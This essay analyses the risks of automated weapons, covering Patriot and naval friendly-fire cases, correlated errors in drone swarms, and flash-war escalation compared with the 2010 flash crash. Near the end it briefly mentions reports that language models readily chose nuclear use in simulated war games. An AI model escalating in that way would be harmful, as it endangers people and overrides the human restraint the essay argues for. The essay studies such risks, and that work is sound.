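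Both views can be right about different systems. To find out which applies to its own, an armed force could record how often supervisors refuse a proposal, how long they take, and how often their refusals prove correct. But a record of 1,000 approvals and no refusals might mean either that the machine made no mistakes or that nobody was checking. To tell the difference, instructors could put 20 proposals they know to be wrong into a realistic exercise, with the pace and communication links that crews would have in war. If the crews reject 18, the veto is worth having, but if they approve nearly all of them, the commander should plan as if the weapon had no supervisor.

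## How fast automated engagements go wrong

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within eleven days and killed three airmen. Soldiers were operating the batteries both times, and the military disciplined nobody. Investigators traced the deaths to combinations of faults, several of which would have been harmless alone.

### The Tornado

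At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado and killed both men on board. The aircraft was at about 5,500 m, descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry.

The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent the radio signal that prompts a friendly aircraft's transponder to identify it, and got no answer. The object met every condition for being classified as a hostile missile, and the rules allowed the crew to defend themselves. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. FlightGlobal reports that the Tornado was 25 km away and that the crew was monitoring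 up to 50 tracks.

Patriot's computer recognised missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a transponder reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The descending Tornado met these criteria. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

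The Tornado's transponder had passed a check on the ground, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. It had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying home without a transponder, but the crew didn't know they needed them. The missile battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as another cause, although a transponder without power would presumably not have answered that query either.

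The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The inquiry uses "autonomous" to describe this separation from headquarters, not automatic firing. With a wider picture of the air traffic, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a transponder that wasn't working.

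Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado too, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A minute is four times the longest decision time that destroyer captains in the Red Sea described, so the crew's training mattered at least as much as the time pressure.

The American investigation focused more on the aircraft. It concluded that the transponder's failure led the Patriot system to misidentify the Tornado and that the Patriot crew fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that a working transponder would have prevented the shot, but it listed seven other contributory factors. The longer list is more useful because transponders will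 sometimes fail, and a defence that treats an aircraft without a transponder signal as a missile will then fire at friendly aircraft.

### The Hornet

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18 Hornets were flying back to their carrier when a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook one for an Iraqi missile. The battery told its command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot. This account comes from a US Central Command summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

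The second report added much less evidence than the crews assumed, because both batteries used the same type of radar and computer, and the centre depended on what the batteries sent it. The summary doesn't explain why a jet looked like a much faster missile.

Scharre (2016) gives a different account in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units stayed on standby to prevent automatic shots. Then, probably because of electromagnetic interference, a battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The operator switched the system to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, but it was in automatic mode, so it fired at once. The Patriot's missile may then have locked on to the Hornet because the jet happened to be nearby.

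Both kinds of error occurred during the war. In *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery recalls that crews saw missiles that didn't exist and American aircraft labelled as missiles. The public evidence doesn't establish which kind led to the death of the Hornet's pilot. In the official account, people gave an order based on false information, while in Scharre's, the operator had forgotten, or never knew, that switching to "ready" amounted to an order to fire.

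| Fault | Tornado | Hornet |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Broad criteria that a descending jet could meet | A jet or interference appeared as a ballistic missile |
| Training | Crews practised against generic threats, with little on false alarms | By Scharre's account, the operator misunderstood the mode |
| Procedure | Planners set the return route without regard to the batteries' positions | The crews treated a second, similar report as confirmation |
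| Communication | No direct link to headquarters | The stations passed on a false track within seconds |
| Equipment | Dead transponder, no cockpit warning | Possible interference between radars |

The army could have corrected some of these faults before the war. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of tests had shown the computer misclassifying aircraft and missiles. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operators' training did not cover it. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to follow everything else in the air. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted identification system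 had also performed poorly in many exercises. The board could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

The Board also compared the number of friendly and enemy objects in the sky. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions during the 30 days of the war, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each target. American Patriot units fired in only 11 engagements, and two of these (18%) were mistakes, though that is only about one mistake per 20,000 friendly flights. The system's largely automatic operation suited a massed missile attack, where nearly everything on the screen would be hostile.

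Misidentification also endangered the Patriot crews. Within days of the Tornado's loss, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed the radar, but nobody died.

### The airliner

In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people, even though their data was largely correct. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters and airliners shared, and flew towards the ship. The captain had less than five minutes to decide, according to the review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that opens the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

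Soon after take-off, a sailor read a military transponder code, which the airliner was not sending, and identified the aircraft as an F-14 fighter. The operator had to adjust the query's range by hand as the aircraft approached. If he left it set on the airfield, the equipment may have read another aircraft's signal. Later, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's own data showed it climbing. Three others agreed, perhaps not independently. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. The crew also overestimated the aircraft's speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

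The first official account after the engagement repeated the mistake, describing an aircraft diving at more than 800 km/h outside the normal air corridor. The investigation found that the aircraft had been slower, climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Kahn and colleagues wrote that the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly. Crowe's review supports the narrower claim that Aegis measured the aircraft's position and height accurately. The makers of Aegis had never claimed it could tell one type of aircraft from another. Crowe also recommended a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew presumably had to work this out by comparing successive height readings.

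A machine would have read the altitude correctly, but it might still have fired. Crowe argued that the crew's errors had probably not decided the outcome. He reasoned that the aircraft came from a military airfield, flew straight at a ship in combat and didn't answer warnings, so it would have remained an "unidentified assumed hostile" even without those errors. Crowe was a navy admiral defending a navy captain, so his argument deserves some suspicion. If he was right, though, software that followed the same rules could have shot down the airliner even with perfect data.

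### Guns that hit the wrong ship

Two defences can also interfere with each other when both work as designed. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi battery fired missiles towards the American battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips that draws missiles away. The Phalanx gun on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett was set to acquire targets automatically, and it fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri, which was 4 to 5 km away and far beyond the gun's effective range, but nobody was hurt.

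The Phalanx on the USS El Paso shot down a target drone in a 1989 exercise, then treated the falling wreck as still a threat and fired again. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of another ship and killed an officer. Human error caused a similar accident in 1996, when a Japanese gunnery officer gave the order to fire too early and a Phalanx shot down the American aircraft towing the target. Both aviators ejected safely.

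In October 2007, a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun fired along a line of neighbouring guns during a South African army exercise and killed nine soldiers. Early reports suggested a computer fault, but the official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. The accident is therefore poor evidence about autonomous weapons, although writers on the subject often cite it. It does show that a powered gun can kill people before anyone can switch it off.

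### The Red Sea in 2024

On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 Super Hornet that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. Houthi forces had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for a cruise missile. The two aviators saw the interceptor turn towards them and ejected in time. About a minute later, a second interceptor passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet.

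The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes what the navy's investigation found. The system that reads transponders had failed repeatedly during the voyage, and the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had also dropped out many times. A helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shots, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was having problems too.

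People made the situation worse. The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and its crew had taken no part in planning the air attack on the Houthis the day before. They ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. The investigation found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong, given all the information available to him. As in 2003, the crew expected missiles and fired at a returning aircraft whose transponder signal they couldn't see.

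Navy officials later found the same identification fault on ships across the fleet. Any of these ships could have lost the signal that marked an aircraft as friendly. The navy has spent more than $55 million correcting such deficiencies in Aegis.

### One hundred drones with the same error

If 100 drones each attack one target, and each has a 1% chance of choosing the wrong one, there will be an average of one wrong strike per mission. How the wrong strikes are spread over many missions depends on whether the drones fail separately or together.

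| | Separate errors | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong strikes per mission | 1 | 1 |
| Missions with none | 37% | 99% |
| Missions with exactly one | 37% | 0% |
| Missions with two or more | 26% | 1% |
| Worst result to expect in 1,000 missions | 5 or 6 | 100 |

When drones make errors independently, the commander will regularly see a wrong strike and can plan for it. But if their errors share a cause, such as a type of vehicle that the software always misidentifies, 99 out of 100 missions can go perfectly while every drone attacks the wrong target in the other one.

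Real swarms lie somewhere between these extremes. The usual measure is the correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the drones always fail together. For n drones with an error rate of p,

variance of wrong strikes = n p (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) r)

The typical deviation from the average is the square root of the variance. For the 100 drones, it is about 1 wrong strike if r is 0 and about 10 if r is 1. A weak correlation (r = 0.1) raises it to 3.3, so missions with many wrong strikes become much more common.

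A shared cause also makes tests misleading. If 100 drones fly one test mission without a mistake, the flight has tested for a shared fault only once, though the manufacturer may count 100 successes. To be 95% confident that such a fault affects fewer than one mission in 100, the manufacturer would need about 300 missions without a mistake. Those missions would also have to cover the same range of conditions as the war.

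Scharre sees this as a major difference between machines and people. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time, whereas a flaw in one weapon probably exists in every copy. He is generally right, but people who share training and displays can also make the same mistake together. Three Patriot stations identified a jet as a missile, and four men on the Vincennes agreed that a climbing airliner was descending.

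The problem Scharre described has become more practical. A source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months. If the drones choose which trucks to attack, as some analysts believe, software that misidentifies one type of truck could repeat the error in hundreds of attacks before anyone updated it.

### How a swarm spreads an error

Drones that share data can also spread one drone's mistake. In the earlier example, four drones in a line averaged their estimates of a truck's position and agreed on about 108 m. Suppose drone D's software freezes and keeps transmitting 200 m while the other three average as before. After ten rounds, the estimate of drone A, the farthest from D, is 140 m. After 50 rounds, which take five seconds at ten rounds a second, it is 196 m, and all four drones have nearly the same wrong position for the truck.

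Designers can make drones ignore reports that differ sharply from the rest. This protects the group from one frozen drone, but it may also discard the report of the only drone with a clear view. The filter helps less against gradual changes. The Lieber Institute article warns that an enemy could distort a swarm's picture slowly over weeks. The sensor readings would still match, so the records would look orderly to an investigator.

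If all the drones in a swarm run the same software, they share its weaknesses, so an intrusion that works on one can spread to the rest. A corrupted update can also reach the whole group before take-off.

Some failures come from interactions that nobody tested. Scharre cites eight F-22 fighters that lost their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. The designers' tests hadn't revealed how the software would handle the crossing. The story comes from a retired general's remarks on television, so the details are uncertain, but it illustrates how several aircraft can fail within moments of each other.

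More testing helps, but it can't cover every combination of conditions. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as fog, jamming, a dead transponder or a missing data link, produce 1,048,576 combinations. At ten minutes each, testing them all would take about 20 years of continuous flying. Engineers can choose a much smaller set of tests that includes every pair of conditions. But the Tornado's loss involved at least a dead transponder, broad criteria, a missing data link and a descent towards the battery, so those tests could have missed it.

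Errors in the code are also hard to eliminate. Scharre quotes an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, which rigorous testing has sometimes reduced to 0.1 to 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even the better rates would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most may never matter. NASA eliminated almost all errors from the space shuttle's code, but that program had only about 500,000 lines, and the work took teams of engineers.

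### Scharre and Perrow on accidents

Scharre defines the risk of an autonomous system as the probability of losing control of it combined with the consequences. He sets aside whether such weapons are lawful or moral and assumes that they work properly most of the time. His central idea is damage potential, the harm a weapon could do before a person corrects it or it stops by itself. In simplified form,

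damage potential = harm per engagement × engagements per minute × minutes until someone stops it

A weapon's ammunition limits how many wrong strikes it can make. If 100 drones attack the wrong targets one after another over ten minutes and a supervisor stops them after one minute, they make ten wrong strikes. If they all attack within 20 seconds, they make all 100 before the supervisor intervenes.

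Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and a pilot has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had a seeker that mistook civilian radars for military ones, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find a wrong target. Each could still destroy only one radar, but a reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking until it ran out of them.

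Scharre concludes that autonomous weapons carry a different kind of risk from weapons that need approval for each target, even if they make fewer mistakes. Approval doesn't prevent every wrong shot, as the Patriot cases show, but it lets people stop after the first few. He argues that a fully autonomous Patriot could have repeated the Tornado mistake many times. This is plausible, because every battery used the same broad criteria and other transponders could have failed too. His argument is weaker for a weapon with one warhead and a few minutes of flight, since these limits restrict the damage anyway.

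In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however hard people work to prevent them. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators expect. In a tightly coupled system, one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in.

His best-known example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where part of the reactor core melted. As Scharre retells it, moisture from a leaking seal shut down two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A second valve opened to relieve the pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one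 after two hours and 20 minutes.

The Patriot batteries of 2003 had some of the same features. Each crew relied on a display that didn't show what had failed, and a launch followed a wrong label within a minute. But Perrow's theory fits the shootdown of the Hornet better than that of the Tornado. If Scharre's account is right, the Hornet was lost because radar interference, a switch and a forgotten setting combined in a way that nobody had foreseen. The army already knew that Patriot could misclassify tracks and that the transponder system was unreliable, so ordinary repairs and better training might have saved the Tornado.

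Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable is also little help in predicting how often they will happen. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance per mission is inevitable over enough missions, but an armed force could reasonably accept that risk. Nuclear power and air travel have become much safer, as Scharre acknowledges. Their operators could learn from each accident over decades without anyone trying to cause the next one, but in war an enemy looks for weaknesses and both sides keep changing their equipment.

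The theory does suggest adding slack between the steps as a remedy. The army's land-based version of Phalanx, for example, automatically marks zones around friendly aircraft where it may not fire. A soldier then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way before approving the shot. The two safeguards are useful together because they are likely to fail for different reasons.

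### When people make the mistake

People who favour more automation reply that these cases don't justify keeping a human in every engagement. People approved the shot at the Tornado, misread the data aboard the Vincennes and ignored calls to cease fire aboard the Gettysburg. Waiting for approval can also get people killed. Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark while its Phalanx gun was on standby. The crew's caution kept the gun from firing, though it might have missed anyway.

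The shootdowns overshadow Patriot's successes in 2003. The Defense Science Board found that the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. None of the nine caused damage or deaths. Nobody can say how many people the missiles would have killed, but a slower defence might have let some through.

Soldiers without any automation also shoot at their own side. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which he commanded a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, so he gave permission to fire. His men wounded two other Rangers. Ramos thinks software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have helped, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision. He believes that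 fighting on the ground requires judging intentions and that computers can't do this.

He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is less clutter. But Patriot and the Gettysburg both misidentified aircraft in such surroundings, so a lack of clutter is not enough when friendly aircraft are present.

People sometimes stop a mistaken attack that an automated weapon would have carried out. During the 1999 air war over Kosovo, an American crew was steering a bomb by its camera towards the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar. Scharre uses the case to argue for combining a machine's accuracy with a person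 who can still call off the attack.

Such incidents can't show whether people or machines make more mistakes. A fair comparison would need similar engagements under both kinds of control, with counts of the wrong shots, the missed threats and the opportunities for each. The inquiries and studies discussed here contain no such data. Even the Tornado case would be hard to classify as human or machine error, since a computer misclassified the aircraft and a crew accepted the label.

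The conclusion can also depend on the denominator. Patriot's two mistakes are 18% of its engagements, or 0.005% of coalition flights. The first figure indicates how far a commander could trust a Patriot launch, and the second indicates the risk to each flight. Neither shows what a battery under full manual control would have done in the same month.

The American research organisation CNA (2017) warned that military systems which don't work well together increase the risk of friendly fire and civilian deaths, and the Patriot and Gettysburg cases support this. CNA also said the problem could be greater with autonomous systems, but this is a forecast. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control. The board's public summary doesn't estimate how many more missiles would get through if operators took longer to decide.

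## How automated forces could escalate a conflict

In most of the accidents described so far, the weapon hit its own side or civilians, and nobody fired back. If an automatic weapon hits an enemy force by mistake and that force fires back automatically, the mistake could set off a series of attacks. Writers on strategy call the extreme case a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs helped drive American share prices down within minutes.

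### The flash-war argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Two automated forces are so close together that either could hit the other within seconds or minutes.
2. Each force responds by itself to what the other does.
3. Neither side knows the other's rules, so nobody can test beforehand how the two will interact.
4. The exchange runs faster than people can understand and stop it.

If all four conditions hold, a false alarm could start a war before either government knows about it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) imagine two swarms facing each other at close range during a political crisis. The software must react to signs of an attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may lose its chance to fight. Sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could cause the swarms to open fire.

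People have caught such errors before. During the Cold War, training tapes loaded by accident and sunlight reflected off clouds both produced false warnings of nuclear attack. In 1983 the Soviet watch officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, so people had time to check the warnings, but two swarms a few kilometres apart would leave them a minute or two.

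The premise about unknown rules is hard to dispute, because armed forces keep their software secret and enemies don't rehearse together. Even harmless programs can interact badly. Altmann and Sauer recall that in 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon rose to $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs kept responding to each other. The rise took weeks, which shows that even a slow exchange can run out of control if nobody is watching.

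The premise that both forces respond automatically is easier to dispute, because it depends on what governments choose. A swarm counter-attacks without human approval only if someone has given it the authority to do so.

### A simple model

Suppose that each reply is k times as large as the action before it:

size of reply n = size of first action × kⁿ

If each reply takes two seconds, ten replies take 20 seconds. The table counts the first action as one attack.

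| k | Size of the tenth reply | All attacks so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 32 |
| 1.5 | 58 | 171 |

Suppose two automated forces respond to each other's attacks, and each reply is k times the size of the action before it. The exchange dies out if k is below 1, but if k is above 1, it grows until people intervene or one side runs out of weapons. If k is 1.5, each reply takes two seconds and people need 30 seconds to stop the exchange, the last reply before they succeed is about 438 times the size of the first action. If each reply took ten seconds, the last would be only about 3.4 times the size of the first action.

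The value of k depends on what the software detects as well as on its rules. If two governments both order replies equal in size to each attack, the intended value of k is 1. But if their sensors count 20% too many attacks, perhaps because of decoys, k is 1.2.

The two sides can also reply in different proportions. If one replies with 1.5 times the force it received and the other with half, each pair of replies multiplies the force by 0.75, and the exchange fades. One cautious side can therefore stop the escalation alone if it accepts being hit harder than it hits back.

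Nobody has measured k for real forces, and it would hardly stay constant during a fight. The model only shows which quantities matter.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The staffs of two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Worries about European debt had already pushed prices down that day. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program that placed the orders aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The company had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts, but this time it took 20 minutes.

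High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell at very high speed, were probably the first buyers. They soon tried to sell the contracts, and much of this trading raised the volume without bringing in new buyers. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but gained only about 200. The price fell by 1.7% in those 15 seconds.

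At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, even though the original program kept selling until about 2:51. This suggests that the pause worked by interrupting the reactions between programs. With only one event, we can't rule out that the price would have recovered anyway. An advisory committee later judged that the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

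In the market for individual shares, pauses made things worse. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy, which helps keep prices stable, had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far. Each firm's pause was prudent, but after the systems stopped, many of the firms cut back their trading or withdrew, leaving some shares with almost no buyers. Some trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

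### How far the comparison goes

The crash shows that automated systems reacting to one another can get out of control without a malfunction. The selling program followed its instructions, but it relied on trading volume, which no longer indicated how many people wanted to buy. A swarm's software could make a similar error if its own side's movements provoked a burst of enemy launches and it treated them as preparation for an attack.

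But a drone takes time to reach its target, while a sell order arrives almost at once. If two swarms are 2 km apart, a drone flying at 40 m/s needs 50 seconds to get from one to the other. If each side's software responds only after a hit, ten responses take more than eight minutes, and people have time to step in. If it responds to launches, both sides could launch ten waves within 20 seconds, but the first drone would still be 30 seconds from its target. Commanders could call the drones back in that time if their radio links worked and they understood what was happening. Guns and short-range missiles would leave them less time.

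Running out of ammunition also ends the exchange, but only after a side has used nearly all of it. With k at 1.5, the side that attacked first would need 103 drones to deliver the tenth reply, so a force of 100 would run out.

Markets also have an authority that can make all traders stop at once. In June 2010 the SEC approved rules that halted trading in a share for five minutes on all American exchanges if its price moved by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that international politics has no such authority. Nor can anyone undo an attack in the way that the exchanges cancelled trades after the crash.

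### What wargames have found

The research organisation RAND ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), an exploratory study of crises and wars fought without nuclear weapons. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and the systems' speed led to escalation that the players hadn't intended.

The wargame's result partly reflects its designers' assumptions about how fast the machines act and how easily people can restrain them, so it is more a warning than a measurement. Researchers would need to run many games, some with slower systems, to separate the effect of speed from those assumptions. The study recommends playing more scenarios.

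Some players in the wargame used the autonomy settings to signal resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw out the steering wheel to show he can't swerve. On a real battlefield, the opponent can't see the setting, so a government would have to announce it. If the opponent didn't believe the announcement, the government would have given up some control without gaining the deterrent effect.

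The study also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. Burgess Laird, who contributed to the study, gives an example in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). A government might reduce its attacks to make room for talks, but weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity could treat the lull as a chance to advance, intensifying a conflict that had seemed to be dying down.

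*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a game about the aftermath of a machine's mistake, which Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran in autumn 2025. Keating played a senior Chinese officer in a crisis over Taiwan. The officers had to decide whether to switch on an AI system that coordinated the defences of all Chinese ships in the region and had reached 95% accuracy in tests. Every group chose the setting that required human approval before firing. A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned and killed American troops. American politicians called for retaliation, and US ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy.

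The malfunction was scripted, so the game gives no evidence of how likely one is. Keating doesn't explain how the system fired despite the approval requirement. But the game illustrates how a machine could make a mistake within seconds and people could then escalate over the following days, which is a slower route to war than the flash-war argument describes.

*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (Axios, 2026) and *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describe games played by language models. These games test the models in a different role from controlling weapons.

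### Reasons to doubt a flash war

A crisis may stay calmer when the machine lost is uncrewed, because nobody has died. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, and wrote that the expected deaths would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. He would probably have found it harder to hold back if Iran had killed a crew.

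However, Altmann and Sauer argue that governments are more willing to use force when they aren't risking their own soldiers. There could be more incidents, each less dangerous. Nobody knows the real figures, but if drones tripled the number of incidents and made each one a quarter as likely to escalate, the overall risk would fall by a quarter, while if each were half as likely to escalate, the risk would rise by half.

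Dozens of countries have had automatic defences such as Phalanx and Aegis for years, and no known war has begun because two such systems reacted to each other.

This is good evidence about defences that fire only at munitions. Shooting down a missile doesn't give the other side's defences anything to fire at, so two warships with automatic guns of this kind could stay near each other for months without exchanging a shot. In the model, k is zero for these defences. It rises when a system automatically attacks whoever fired, and Altmann and Sauer note that some advanced systems can already do this.

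Nobody has documented a flash war, but few opposing forces have met all four premises. In Ukraine, people still launch the drones, and constant fighting would make an accidental exchange hard to notice. Even if fully automated forces went through ten crises without a flash war, the risk per crisis could still be as high as about one in four, using the usual 95% confidence level.

Horowitz (2026), a former Pentagon official, thinks the evidence is too thin to support even a weak empirical claim about how AI affects the risk of nuclear war. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he points out that many of the warnings assume armed forces will act against their own interests, since leaders want to control escalation and militaries want systems that work. Faster detection could also give leaders more time to think. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable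 Nuclear Future?*, likewise found that automation could give leaders more time in a crisis, although the need to fight at machine speed could increase unintended escalation.

Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest while a technology is new and armed forces trust it too much. Later, for example after an accident, they may trust it too little and miss warnings it could have given. If he is right, the absence of a flash war so far is weak evidence about the next few years, when many forces will be using their first swarms.

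### The pressure to strike first

Fast swarms could also lead a government to start a war deliberately because it is afraid to wait. Suppose it expects to lose 30 units of military strength if it attacks first and 60 if the enemy does. If it waits and the enemy doesn't attack, it loses nothing. With p as the probability that the enemy is about to attack, striking first gives the smaller expected loss when

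p > loss if we strike first / loss if they strike first

Here the threshold is 30/60, or 50%. If both sides acquire swarms that can destroy much of an opponent's force before it can react, the losses might become 20 and 90, and the threshold falls to 22%. Each government also knows that the other's threshold has fallen, which gives it more reason to expect an attack. The calculation leaves out all the other harms of war, so a real government would need to be more certain than this that an attack was coming before it attacked first.

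Altmann and Sauer say swarms strengthen the incentive because they don't risk the attacker's soldiers, can be cheap, and can overwhelm a defence from many directions. None of these features is new by itself. Laird adds that leaders who expect to lose at machine speed may also escalate during a war, possibly to nuclear weapons.

Targets that serve both conventional and nuclear forces are the most dangerous to attack. In Laird's example, Russia has invaded the Baltic states around 2030, and NATO sends swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. NATO wants to drive out the invaders, but Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same networks, so Russian leaders might think NATO is preparing to disarm them. They would then feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while they still could.

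Horowitz doubts that drones will soon be able to disarm a major nuclear power. An attacker would have to track all of its mobile missile launchers at once, pass on their positions and hit them before they moved. Finding submarines is harder still, because underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly. Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025 damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia didn't answer with a nuclear strike. That also counts against the most alarming predictions, although the attack left most of Russia's nuclear forces intact.

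Countries with smaller or more exposed nuclear arsenals have more reason to worry. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, could be more tempted to automate parts of their nuclear forces. Leaders who fear a very fast defeat might also let local commanders launch without further orders, or plan to launch as soon as they receive warning of an attack. But nuclear powers have long planned for conventional defeat, so a faster defeat would not necessarily change their decisions.

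A government can lower its own temptation to strike first by hiding, dispersing or sheltering its forces. In the example, if this reduced the loss from an enemy's first strike from 90 to 40, the threshold would return to 50%. These steps don't need the other side's agreement and don't threaten it.

### Ways to slow an exchange

Governments could apply several brakes to an automated exchange.

| Measure | Can one side adopt it alone? | Can the other side check it? |
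|---|---|---|
| No automatic retaliation | Yes | Hardly, because it is a software setting |
| A cap on attacks without a new order | Yes | Hardly |
| A delay before each counter-attack | Yes | Hardly |
| A separation zone | Partly, by pulling back | Yes, if radar or satellites can see the forces |
| A hotline and notice of accidents | No | It can check that a message arrived, but not that it is true |

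A rule against automatic retaliation would do the most to prevent a flash war. Weapons could still shoot down incoming drones and missiles by themselves, but a person would have to order any attack on the force that launched them. The drawback is that the enemy might destroy some of the defender's weapons before anyone gave the order.

A cap can limit escalation even if only one side has it. In the example where k is 1.5, suppose the side that attacked first may make only 20 attacks without a new order. The exchange ends after seven replies and about 49 attacks, instead of reaching 171 attacks after ten replies. If the cap applies to each drone instead of the whole force, a large swarm can still make hundreds of attacks.

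One side can also delay its replies. If it waits ten extra seconds each time, the two forces exchange four or five replies in 30 seconds instead of 15, and the last is five to eight times the size of the first action instead of 438 times. An enemy who learned of the delay could try to destroy the swarm during those ten seconds, so the delay should apply only to counter-attacks. The stock market crash also showed the danger of pausing the systems that provide stability.

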